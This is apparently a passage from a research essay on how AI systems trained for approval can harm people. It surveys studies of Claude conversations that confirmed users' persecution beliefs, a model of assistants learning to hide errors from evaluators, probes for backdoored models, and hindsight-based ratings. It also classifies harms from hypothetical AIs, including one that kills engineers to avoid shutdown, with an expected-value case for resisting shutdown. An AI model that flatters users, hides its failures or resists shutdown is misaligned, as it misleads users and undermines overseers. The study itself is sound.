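Experiments use artificial chatbots and paid participants, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*. They ran automatic classifiers over 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, searching for exchanges that could *disempower* users by leaving them with false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions that did not fit their values.

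Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that someone was persecuting them. In other kinds of severe cases, it called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending it.

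The researchers then applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

This is only a correlation. The people who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some users may also have wanted to hand over a decision, which is not always harmful. But if these conversations had bothered users at the time, the ratings should have been lower, not higher.

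Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would select against disempowering answers better than users do. They used 360 invented prompts that were likely to draw out such answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a standard Anthropic reward model chose among them. This made little difference to how often the answers were disempowering. The reward model did not favor disempowering answers, as users seemed to, but it did not reliably reject them either.

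### Judging from a partial view

People can also be satisfied because they don't know what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what an AI learns when its evaluators see only part of what it does.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the user judges it by a log. The assistant can try a difficult installation openly, so that any errors appear in the log, or it can hide them. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a working installation is worth 6 to the user. A visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden one is worth −7 because he doesn't know he needs to fix anything. On average, trying openly is worth (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 and hiding errors is worth (6 − 7)/2 = −0.5.

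The user sees it differently. If the log doesn't mention the installation, he thinks there is a probability p that it failed and the assistant hid the error. Otherwise, he assumes that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. A hidden failure therefore looks to him like −7p, and the policy of hiding errors looks as if it is worth

(6 − 7p) / 2

If he is trusting and p is 10%, this comes to 2.65, far more than the 0.5 for trying openly. Training on his choices would teach the assistant to hide its errors whenever p is below about 71%.

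Lang and colleagues proved a general version of this. Training on such feedback favors whatever looks best to the evaluator, given what he sees and believes. If the same events always look the same to him, and the behavior that looks best is not truly the best, then the trained AI must show at least one of two faults compared with a truly best AI that doesn't look best to him. One is *deceptive inflation*, where the AI looks better than the best one would and people overestimate it more. The other is *overjustification*, where the AI keeps people from underestimating it but achieves less as a result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends her whole weekly hour with her adviser going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

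Knowing exactly what the evaluator can see doesn't always solve the problem. When the installation works, the log is the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. So the user's choices can't show whether he minds that setting in those cases, no matter how many he makes. In four small simulations, the researchers adjusted the training to account for the user's partial view. The assistant learned the best behavior in three and failed in the fourth because of this kind of ambiguity.

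The assistant in these examples need not care about people at all. Its training rewards the appearance of good work, and a satisfied user is part of that appearance. Lang and colleagues suggest giving some evaluators a full view of what the AI did, which takes more resources, and giving others a partial view. In the city's case, a few doctors could review complete patient records while everyone else rated single answers.

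### Would captives complain?

Measuring satisfaction should at least reveal the cruder failures. If an AI locks Ben in his house to keep him safe, he will complain, and so would a whole city of people treated the same way. The second premise of the argument is false in this case, because pursuing safety doesn't reliably make people content. The people whom Mink kept in a room to talk would complain too, unless Mink had drugged them.

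We should therefore expect captives to complain unless they have changed or no longer can. The humanoids in Williamson's story operated on anyone who resisted, and each operation would have reduced complaints. Dead or frozen people don't complain either, so overseers who count complaints also need to count the people who are able to make them.

No present AI can perform surgery on its critics, but a milder version of the problem can occur without it. Carroll and colleagues showed that a system that gains from changing what people want may do so gradually. Complaints are then most useful early on, before the AI has changed people's preferences.

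Overseers could also show people whom the AI has not affected, such as residents of the next city, a typical day in the life of the adviser's heaviest users and ask whether they would want to live like that. The AI would not have changed these people's preferences. But their answers would not be conclusive, because people tend to favor the life they already have, as De Brigard's students seemed to when many of them chose to stay in the experience machine.

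### Regret

An AI that seeks approval can please someone today with advice that she regrets next month, so later regret is one way to tell it from an AI that serves her well. The Claude study provides some evidence about this, as Sharma and colleagues looked both for conversations that might disempower someone and for signs that this had actually happened.

In about 50 summarized cases, people had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." Thumbs-up ratings were far less common than average in conversations with signs that people had acted against their values, and in those where people had taken on value judgments that were not their own.

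By contrast, conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average. In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in things like coordinated surveillance. Some lost money, ended relationships or got into legal trouble, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret.

These results overstate how well regret indicates harm. The researchers could often identify a harmful action only because the user expressed regret, so the low ratings for those conversations are not surprising. Someone who acted on bad advice would not appear in the data if they never realized it was bad, or if they realized it a year later and didn't tell Claude.

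### Judgments made later

Regret depends on learning how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which people did learn this. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings that a language model gave immediately after a conversation, and another on ratings it gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

Two hundred people then used one chatbot or the other to shop for a product that had to meet some requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to do. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

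| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Here a benefit of −1 means the person bought a product that fails the requirement, 0 means they bought nothing, and 1 means they bought the cheapest product that meets it. Nothing in the first ratings suggests that one chatbot was leading people into bad purchases, but this is clear from the later ratings.

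Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to check, and the researchers made sure that every buyer found out. Nobody made sure that the Claude users who believed they were under surveillance learned the truth. Hindsight also works only if the AI has not changed the standards by which a person judges the outcome. The woman with the electrodes, for example, would still give the highest rating fifty years after the operation.

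### Outcomes that don't depend on approval

The city could measure residents' health instead of asking what they think of the health adviser. Suppose their health has improved, and that this was 80% likely with a good adviser but only 30% likely with an approval-seeker. The probability that the adviser is an approval-seeker would then fall from 14% to about 6%. One measure that isn't driven by approval can be stronger evidence than ten more years of low complaint rates.

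People may trust an AI's advice enough to follow it without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The figure was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Compared with casual conversation, the advice had no significant effect on well-being two weeks later.

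The advice did no detectable harm either, so the trial is not evidence of a bad AI. It shows that people will act on an AI's advice whether or not it makes them better off. The trial also relied on people's own reports of their well-being. Flattery affects such reports less than it affects people's ratings of the chatbot, but the woman with the electrodes would still score very high. Medical records, debts and the opinions of a user's friends depend less on how content the user feels.

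But outcomes change slowly and have many causes. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in general mood after three weeks between people who used sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes that an updated report on the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found no significant effects from the kinds of conversation the researchers assigned. A study that finds no effect may have been too short or may have measured the wrong thing.

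Somebody must also decide which outcomes count as good. If the city measured only survival, it would give a high score to an AI that took away Ruth's boat. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, agree in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that the preferences used in training don't necessarily match what helps people flourish. But they warn that building AI to promote flourishing can turn into paternalism if its designers impose their own idea of a good life. They want users and communities to choose the goals. The city would also lose an independent check if it started training the adviser on the health figures, because the adviser might then learn to improve the figures instead of people's health.

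### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal workings could in principle get around this problem, since two systems that please people equally might still represent different goals. Wen and colleagues tried a limited version of this, using a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when their models were giving flawed answers.

The same kind of probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared. On the models that had become misleading through ordinary feedback training, it did no better than guessing, possibly because these models did not internally represent their answers as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect.

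That result comes from testing one method on small models from 2024, and internal states can reveal more. Jain and colleagues used them to separate kinds of sycophancy that looked much alike in the text. But recognizing a flawed answer or a kind of flattery is easier than establishing a model's ultimate goals. Researchers can practice on models whose goals they have chosen, such as the one Anthropic trained to exploit errors in reward models. However, Wen and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that a method that finds a planted goal will also find one that arose by accident.

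## Testing the three categories on hard cases

An AI that drugs people to keep them content harms them, but it doesn't hate them and it hasn't overlooked them. This suggests an argument against dividing harm into terminal, instrumental and incidental:

1. The three categories should cover every harm that a misaligned AI does to people.
2. AIs with goals about people would do some harm that fits none of the three.
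3. So the division is incomplete.

Nobody seems to have published the three categories as a complete list, and Baumann and Greenblatt are modest about their similar lists. Baumann added natural s-risks because his other two classes did not capture every scenario. Greenblatt gives three "main" reasons people might die.

The three categories can miss a harm that is part of what the AI is trying to achieve but that the AI does not seek *as* harm. They would cover every case if "incidental" meant only "not sought", because an AI either seeks a harm for its own sake, seeks it for the sake of something else, or does not seek it. But incidental harm, as defined earlier, also contributes nothing to the AI's goal, which excludes a harm that is part of that goal.

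The argument also has to be limited to AIs that have goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that some AIs may have no stable objective, and that misuse, unreliable execution and organizational failure can also cause harm. If a hospital's AI confuses two patients with the same surname, the mistake's relation to the AI's goal explains very little.

### Taking the harm away

To find out which category a harm belongs to, we can imagine removing it without using any of the AI's resources or changing anything else. The AI that tortures prisoners would refuse to let the torture end, or would start it again, whereas the pi-computing AI would not care if somebody fed the farmers.

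The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, uses a similar idea to define intention. He says people intend an effect if their action would at least partly fail without it. His example is Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. The court convicted Barrett of murder, but he did not act in order to kill anyone, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone had survived.

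Instrumental harm is harder to identify this way. The AI that killed its engineers to stop them from switching it off would have been equally satisfied if they had fallen into a harmless sleep. It would therefore accept an outcome in which they lived, just as the pi-computing AI would accept the rescue of the farmers.

Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, uses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett to explain what goes wrong. A bomber attacks civilians to demoralize the enemy, then claims that he only needed them to *appear* dead until the war was over, and that he would have been just as pleased if his bombs had somehow knocked them out instead. Fitzpatrick replies that this proves only that he didn't want the deaths for their own sake. He had no way to knock the civilians out, so killing them was his way of making them look dead.

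We therefore need two versions of the removal test. In the *generous* version, the harm disappears but whatever it achieved for the AI remains, so the engineers are alive but still can't reach the switch. In the *strict* version, whatever depended on the harm disappears too, so the engineers are alive and standing next to the switch. The AI would object in both versions if the harm is terminal, only in the strict version if it is instrumental, and in neither if it is incidental.

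Tests like this are difficult to run on real systems because it is hard to change one fact in a conversation and leave everything else equal. Ward and colleagues tried theirs on GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana". When the user suggested a banana for breakfast, GPT-4 stopped hinting, but when he suggested an apple, it kept going. The test gave the right answer in this case. But GPT-4 also translated some French instructions for making an explosive, and then refused to translate them when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the extra sentence drew attention to what the instructions were for, but under the test, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The test is therefore most useful for imagined AIs whose goals we can specify.

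### Five cases

The table applies the generous version to the main goals about people. No published source appears to have done this, and some of the verdicts could be disputed.

| What the AI wants, and how it gets it | Harm | What if the harm disappeared but its effects remained? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, through flattery | A man wrongly believes he was right in a quarrel | Fine, if he still approved of the AI | Instrumental |
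| Approval, through flattery | He loses the friend he quarreled with | Fine, since the AI gained nothing from this | Incidental |
| Attention, through dependence | A woman can't bring herself to close an app | Fine, if she kept using it anyway | Instrumental |
| Attention, through dependence | She loses her evenings | Impossible, since her evenings are what the AI wants | Hard to place |
| Constant contentment, through drugs | The drug damages people's livers | Fine, if they stayed content | Incidental |
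| Constant contentment, through drugs | People can't grieve when someone they love dies | Impossible, since a grieving person is not content | Hard to place |
| Safety, through captivity | Ben can't leave his house | Fine, if he were just as safe outside | Instrumental |
| Constant admirers, through stand-ins | People die to make room for creatures bred to approve | Fine, if the AI still had the room | Instrumental |
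| Constant admirers, through stand-ins | People whom the AI rewires can't disapprove of anything it does | Impossible, since the AI wants admirers who never disapprove | Hard to place |

Most of these harms fit the three categories, and Ben's confinement is a clear example. The AI locks the door because of the traffic, and it would open the door if the street became as safe as his living room. If we let him out and left the traffic as it was, the AI would object, which shows that his confinement served its goal.

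A model by Ward and colleagues shows why the woman's dependence on the app fits too. In the model, a recommender system scores 1 if a user watches and 0 if she doesn't, and she will watch either something she likes or something addictive. Either one gets the system a perfect score, so the scoring doesn't favor addiction itself. If she falls asleep with the app running, the system gets the score without doing anything.

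The categories classify harms rather than AIs, since one AI can cause more than one kind of harm. The flattering AI does instrumental harm when it misleads the man and incidental harm when he loses his friend.

### When the harm is part of the goal

In the three hard cases, the harm is part of the state that the AI seeks. *Constitutive harm* is a convenient name for this, though not an established term. The idea behind it comes from Fitzpatrick's work.

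In a story by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a large man is stuck in the only exit from a flooding cave, and the explorers inside can escape only by blowing him up with dynamite. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote the excuse Foot imagines them giving: "We didn't want to kill him ... only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thinks the excuse is ridiculous, but it is hard to say why, since the explorers would have been delighted if he had survived.

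Fitzpatrick answers that the man's being blown to pieces *constitutes* his being killed, rather than *causing* it. The explorers therefore can't aim at one without aiming at the other, just as an archer can't aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. The case is different when a driver turns a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track, where it kills someone. Turning the trolley causes that death but is a separate event, so the driver can aim at turning the trolley without aiming at the death.

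The explorers' goal is to get out of the cave, so the harm in Fitzpatrick's example is in their means. The same relation can hold between harm and a goal. If an AI wants a woman to use an app from eight until midnight, and she does, her use of the app is itself the loss of her evening, rather than a cause of it.

Her loss is not instrumental, because the AI does not seek her evenings as a means to anything else. It is not incidental either, because her evenings are the AI's goal. It might be terminal, since the AI seeks them for their own sake, but the AI's behavior, unlike the torturer's, does not depend on whether people are worse off. If the prisoners came to enjoy what the torturer did to them, it would stop and look for something that hurt. If the woman decided, after careful thought and with good reason, that her evenings on the app were the best part of her life, the AI would carry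 on as before.

Saying that an AI doesn't seek a state "as harm" describes what the AI would do if that state stopped being bad for people, not what the AI feels.

Some harms that follow from such a goal are not constitutive. Fitzpatrick imagines someone who cuts an attacker on Monday in order to escape, and the attacker dies of the wound on Tuesday. The death is a separate event that the cut causes but does not constitute. Similarly, if the woman is so tired that she loses her job three months later, that harm is incidental. Fitzpatrick accepts that some cases in between are unclear, but points out that we can still tell the clear cases apart, just as we can tell day from night despite dusk.

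He also makes an exception for connections that depend on other people's rules. Suppose a university denies financial aid to any student who gets an F. A teacher who knows and dislikes this rule can fail a student without intending her to lose her aid, because somebody else made the rule. Similarly, if an insurer canceled the policy of anyone who used the app for four hours a day, we could blame the insurer for the lost policy even though the AI's goal was four hours of use.

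Fitzpatrick argues that a pilot who destroys a whole district to kill one fighter can't call the other deaths a side effect, because destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it. This is awkward for the standard example of incidental harm, an AI that takes Earth apart for its materials. By the same reasoning, that AI would kill everyone as a means, so their deaths would be instrumental. They still wouldn't be constitutive harm, because the AI's goal is the materials and it would do the same to an empty planet, whereas an AI whose goal is to take people's evenings couldn't pursue it without people.

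### Whose description of the goal?

Suppose the AI that wants constant contentment represents its goal as a certain pattern of brain activity in every human being. That description doesn't mention grief, but a man with this brain activity would feel only contentment at his wife's funeral. He might describe the goal quite differently if he were still able to object to it.

If we go by an AI's own description of its goal, almost no AI seeks harm. His inability to grieve looks like a by-product, so it counts as incidental. Even the torturer's goal could be that certain nerves fire in a certain pattern, and it would then do no terminal harm either. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) responds to an old objection of this kind, that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm.

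An AI's description can also be wrong. Ward and colleagues tie intention to what an agent believes. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle, but he did not intend to do it by running over that pedestrian. Similarly, an AI that counts a stored brain scan as a living person might scan and destroy everyone without intending to kill anyone, because it believes they are all still alive.

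Ward and colleagues also have a version of their test that relies only on behavior, so it doesn't require access to the AI's beliefs. But it assumes that the observers and the AI represent the situation in the same way. The scanning AI doesn't keep track of deaths, so this assumption fails when we test whether it was trying to cause them.

The alternative is to classify a goal by what it would mean for people. All three hard cases then look terminal, because the AI seeks, as an end in itself, a world where nobody can grieve. This avoids excusing an AI because of how it represents its goal, but it makes the classification depend on what is good for people, which is disputed. A hedonist might say that people who can't grieve have lost nothing, in which case there is no harm to classify.

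Lawyers face a similar problem. Duff discusses a Mr. Steane, who was trapped in Germany with his family when the Second World War began. After the Germans threatened him and his family, he made radio broadcasts for them. An English court convicted him of acting with intent to assist the enemy, but an appeal court overturned the conviction. If "assisting" an enemy means making its success more likely, any assistance was a separate effect of his broadcasts, and he could deny that he intended it. If it means doing what the enemy tells you for its benefit, then broadcasting *was* assisting. Duff argues that the ordinary meaning of the words can't settle this, because the court has to decide what kind of conduct the law should prohibit.

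Our disapproval may also influence our answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. For example, someone might say that a man intended a worker's death if he turned a trolley onto the worker to save a rare wildflower, but not if he did it to save five people. Similarly, a reader horrified by an AI that puts electrodes in people's brains may be quicker to say that it aims at harm than a reader who thinks it merely made a mistake.

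We could also ask what the AI's makers intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' test but applies it to the design, so an outcome is intentional if the algorithm is structured as it is in order to cause that outcome. This seems right for a company that builds an app to make people dependent on it, even if the app itself only pursues hours of use. It is less useful for a misaligned AI, whose goals are by definition not the ones its makers intended.

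Fitzpatrick offers a compromise between the AI's description and ours. An agent that aims at one thing also aims at whatever that thing constitutes, if the connection is natural and the agent knows about it. A very capable AI would know that people who are content at every moment can't grieve, even if "grief" appears nowhere in its goal. On this account, the AI seeks the loss of grief, but not because the loss is bad for people. This answer is reasonable but not settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a clear solution to the problem of which harms are too close to an agent's means to count as side effects.

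### Greenblatt's footnote

In his Redwood Research notes on deaths from AI takeover, Greenblatt groups an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it with AIs that want people dead. He can do this because a footnote defines "death" to include changing someone without their informed consent, if they would consider the change about as bad as death or if it turns them into an extremely different person. In effect, he classifies the AI's goal by what it would do to people.

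This lets his estimates include a disaster that a count of living bodies would miss, since the rewired people would still walk, talk and rate the AI highly. His definition also depends on consent, so scanning someone's brain and running the copy on a computer counts as death only if she doesn't agree to it and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection.

Greenblatt also excludes from the count any human-like beings that the AI creates later and that don't descend from people now living. One commenter on the notes expected that if an AI took over with some goal about humans, the usual result would be crude simulated humans constantly saying "amazing work!!!" If everyone else were dead, Greenblatt would still call this extinction.

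But his category now includes both an AI that wants people dead and one that wants them alive and adoring. A reader can't tell how much of the risk he assigns to active motives comes from hatred and how much from a wish for approval. The definition also excludes milder versions of the same harm, since neither Ben in his locked house nor someone whom the AI has made only slightly more approving is dead. Greenblatt mentions in another footnote that people could suffer fates other than death that are as bad or worse. An estimate of fatalities can reasonably leave out nonfatal harms, but a classification of harms would need to include them.

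Baumann puts a comparable case in the opposite category. He worries that people might one day make violent entertainment using artificial minds that can suffer, and he cites gladiator fights as evidence that many people enjoy such things. He classes this suffering as incidental, which makes sense if the audience would be just as happy with fictional characters, who can't suffer. But when a Roman crowd came to see men wounded, the harm was part of what they wanted, as the loss of independent judgment is part of the goal of Greenblatt's AI. Each author can defend his choice by his own definitions, but a reader who knew only the labels would think the two cases had little in common.

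### A strong claim and a weak claim

The argument that the three categories are incomplete can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, some of the harm done by AIs with goals about people fits none of the categories. In the weak sense, all of that harm fits a category, but the labels leave out what matters about it.

The strong claim is true if terminal harm must be sought as harm and incidental harm must contribute nothing to the AI's goal. If we relax either condition, each of the three hard cases fits one of the categories. So the strong claim depends mostly on how we define "terminal" and "incidental". It also applies to only some of the harm these AIs would do, since flattery and captivity fit the existing categories well.

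The weak claim matters more, and it applies even to harms that are easy to classify. Ben's confinement and the killing of the engineers are both correctly classified as instrumental. But the AI that confines Ben needs him alive and would let him out if the street were safe, while the AI that kills its engineers has no further use for them. Someone who knew only that a harm was instrumental could not tell whether the AI would confine people or kill them.

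The labels can also mislead us about what would help. If a harm is instrumental, we can try to give the AI another way to get what it wants, for example by making Ben's street safer. If a harm is incidental, the AI may be able to avoid it easily. Neither approach works for constitutive harm. An AI that took the woman's evenings more gently would still be taking her evenings, so we would have to change its goal or limit its power to pursue it. Calling this harm incidental therefore suggests an easy solution that doesn't exist. Calling it terminal wrongly suggests that the AI is against her, when it would not mind her having wonderful mornings.

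As Fischer and colleagues explain, the philosopher Warren Quinn asked whether an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and whether they are harmed as a result. This test avoids the question of whether the agent intends harm. AIs that want people's approval, attention, contentment or safety would all meet it, but the pi-computing AI that starves the farmers would not.

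Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn was trying to identify agents who aim at evil, but his wording also includes someone who had something *good* in mind for the victims and harmed them inadvertently. This objection is serious if the purpose is to decide how much to blame someone. For classifying AIs, the broader wording may be an advantage, because some of the hardest AIs to classify do have something good in mind for people.

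Quinn's distinction works less well when an AI uses stand-ins for people, such as creatures bred to approve of it. If the AI kills people only because they occupy land it needs for those creatures, the people play no part in its purpose. Their deaths would then be classed with the farmers' deaths, even though the AI killed them in order to be admired.

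## Malice, indifference and misguided benevolence

The AI that locked Ben in his house and the AI that killed its engineers both did instrumental harm. Most people would still see a large difference between them, because the first seems to mean well. A rival scheme builds on this difference. It classifies harm by the AI's attitude to people, which may be malicious, indifferent, or benevolent but misguided, instead of by the role that harm plays in the AI's plans.

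### The trodden hand

The philosophical background is *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on free will by the English philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963). He imagines someone treading on his hand by accident while trying to help him, out of contemptuous disregard for his existence, or from a wish to injure him. The pain could be the same each time, but he would resent the contempt or the malice in a way he would not resent the accident. He argues that we care a great deal whether other people's actions show goodwill, indifference or ill will, and that we demand at least some goodwill from the people we deal with.

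He says something similar about gratitude. You will probably be grateful to a neighbor who clears the snow from your path because she likes you. If she clears it to get her own cart through, you benefit just as much but have no reason to thank her.

Strawson wanted to explain blame and forgiveness, not to classify dangers. But his three attitudes often appear in writing about AI.

### Who has applied the idea to AI

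In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether AI would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". In a section of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) headed "Indifference, Not Malice", Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argued that robots that resent their low status belong in science fiction, and that the more plausible danger is an AI with another use for the energy that keeps people alive. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) compares such an AI to people who destroy an anthill while building a motorway, and adds that a well-meaning superintelligence could be dangerous too.

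The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, last updated in 2013, describes all three attitudes. According to the FAQ, a machine with the wrong motivations might set out to exterminate us, but it is more likely that a machine whose goals had looked safe would take the resources we need to survive. A machine with apparently benevolent goals might rewire people so that they were happiest sitting in jars.

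In *AIShield*, a Lifeboat Foundation program, Bach, Berleant and Potapov also list three routes to disaster, but they divide them differently. Someone might design an AI to be malevolent, an AI with human-like emotions might turn malevolent as some humans do, or a badly designed benevolent AI might do great harm while pursuing its goals. They consider the last the most important. Their list has no separate class for indifference.

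The closest match is *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018). It has separate headings for AIs that ignore humanity, AIs that kill people for resources, AIs that somebody programmed to be evil, and "Failures of benevolent AI". But it mainly classifies risks by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the catastrophe. Nobody seems to have made a separate classification of AI attitudes toward people, with definitions and a rule for hard cases.

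Without definitions, writers use the words in incompatible ways. *Unethical Research* (2016) is about how people could create a malevolent AI, but says a hazardous system need only be neutral to our needs. *Godseed* (2014) lists indifference to someone's suffering among examples of malevolent acts. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), which classifies the risks of present-day systems, attributes malice only to the people who misuse them.

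The last usage makes sense for tools. If a terrorist orders an obedient AI to attack a city, the malice is his, and the AI may be indifferent to the victims. But he might build an AI that wants people to suffer and keeps hunting them after his death. The AI's own goal would then be malicious, even though he gave it that goal.

### Where the scheme does well

Protective captivity has an obvious place in this scheme. Turchin and Denkenberger's list of benevolent AI failures includes an AI that puts people in jail-like conditions to prevent physical injury. They don't have to decide whether the confinement is a means to the AI's goal or part of it.

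The scheme also fits how people ordinarily judge each other. A mother who locks her teenage son in his room to keep him away from a dangerous party and a kidnapper who locks him up for ransom both confine him as a means to something else. But his friends would judge the two very differently and expect them to behave differently. If the boy began to despair, his mother would probably look for another way to protect him, whereas the kidnapper would worry only if the despair put the ransom at risk.

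### From people or for people

Approval-seekers and engagement-seekers are harder to classify. A chatbot that wants a woman's time isn't malicious, because it doesn't want her to be worse off. It isn't indifferent in the way the pi-computing AI is, because it can't succeed without her or some other user. But it isn't benevolent either, because her welfare isn't its goal. If it helps with her taxes to keep her talking, it is like the neighbor who clears the path for her own cart.

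A scheme from political philosophy comes closer to this distinction. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper by Inoue, applies Aristotle's classification, which sorts governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit. A single ruler is a king if he rules for the common good and a tyrant if he rules for his own. An AI that kept people as a source of praise would be a tyrant by this standard. However, Inoue also classes as tyranny a single AI that simply disregards human interests, which puts the approval-seeker in the same class as the pi-computing AI. Living under the two would be very different, because the approval-seeker needs people to praise it.

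"Benevolent" also often describes the AI's makers rather than the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger's main example of a benevolent failure is the familiar AI that measures happiness by smiles and covers the universe with printed ones. To explain what would happen to people, they refer back to their section on AIs that *ignore* humanity. In an example from Bach and colleagues, an AI with the goal of eradicating malaria does so by eradicating all mammals. MIRI describes one that ends human suffering by killing everyone. The programmers in these stories meant well, but the AIs are indifferent to people. All three goals fail the absence test because they could be met on an empty planet.

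Even after we remove these cases, the third class contains two quite different kinds of AI:

- *Mistaken care*: the AI wants what is good for people, but is wrong about what that is or about its right to decide for them.
- *Concern without care*: the AI wants people to be in some state, whether or not that state is good for them.

The division follows Darwall's distinction between caring about someone and merely wanting them to be a certain way. AIs that seek approval or engagement belong in the second group.

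Protective captivity is no longer easy to classify, since Ben's guardian could belong to either group. The test is still whether evidence that Ben is miserable would give the guardian a reason to let him out.

Some cases stay unclear until somebody presents such evidence. An AI that freezes people in amber may believe that continued existence is good for them, and an argument could then change its mind. But if people's continued existence is simply its goal, it could accept the whole argument and keep freezing them. The AI's own explanation may not help, since the manipulative model that Williams and colleagues trained also justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

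Such evidence will not correct every form of mistaken care, since the AI that disabled Ruth's boat was already right about her welfare. Carlsmith suggests that being nice to others involves responding directly to their preferences, so that someone's objection to an action is itself a reason against it. He doesn't think this reason is always decisive, and he rejects the view that morality consists only of satisfying preferences, partly because some preferences are sadistic.

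We also need to say whom an AI is benevolent towards. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two AIs, one that cares only about humans and one that cares about every living thing on Earth. Humans might live happily under either, but the second AI could regard the first as evil. Carlsmith points out that a sufficiently powerful utilitarian could in theory kill everyone to make room for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Such an AI might be benevolent towards the minds it planned to create, but its attitude to the people it killed would be much like that of an AI that wanted their atoms for paperclips.

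### The objection that AIs have no attitudes

Someone could object to all of this because machines don't love, hate or despise anybody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, argues in one section that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question. Describing a machine as ambitious or resentful may be convenient, but it can hide what causes the harm by making the danger seem to depend on the machine developing human-like hostility.

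The analysis explains how an AI could resist being switched off without any hostility. Let U be a number that the AI's decision rule assigns to each possible course of events, and let V be the average value of U that the AI can expect from a plan. The rule favors staying on when

V(stay on) > V(accept shutdown)

Suppose U is 1 if a bridge gets built and 0 if it doesn't. The AI has a 90% chance of finishing the bridge if it keeps running, and another team has a 60% chance if the AI accepts shutdown. Expected U is 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so the rule favors staying on whether or not the AI hates the engineers.

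*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes from this kind of reasoning only that some mechanisms of dangerous behavior do not require malevolence. It also warns that a trained system may not follow the rule in the model. A rule that gave weight to authorized shutdown could favor cooperating with the engineers, and even an AI with a reason to resist might be unable to.

This conclusion refutes the idea that only a malicious AI is dangerous, but not the attitude scheme, which already has a class for AIs that are dangerous without malice. The complaint about psychological language is more serious, because people may relax when they hear that an AI is not malicious, or picture warm feelings it doesn't have when they hear that it is benevolent.

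But we can define the attitudes without mentioning feelings. We need to know only what an AI's goal depends on and what information would make the AI change course:

| Attitude | What the goal depends on | If the AI learned that its plan was bad for people |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | People being worse off | It would have more reason to continue |
| Indifference | Nothing about people | It would continue |
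| Concern without care | People being in some state | It would continue |
| Mistaken care | How well people's lives go | It would look for another plan |

The last column assumes that the news affects nothing else the AI wants. An approval-seeker would also look for another plan if it expected people to find out and complain.

On this reading, the labels describe part of the mechanism. Both the pi-computing AI and the approval-seeker could have a reason to resist shutdown, and the inequality above would look the same for both. But the first would have no use for people afterwards, while the second would want to keep them or make substitutes for them. We can predict this difference only if we know whether and how U depends on people, and the labels describe that dependence.

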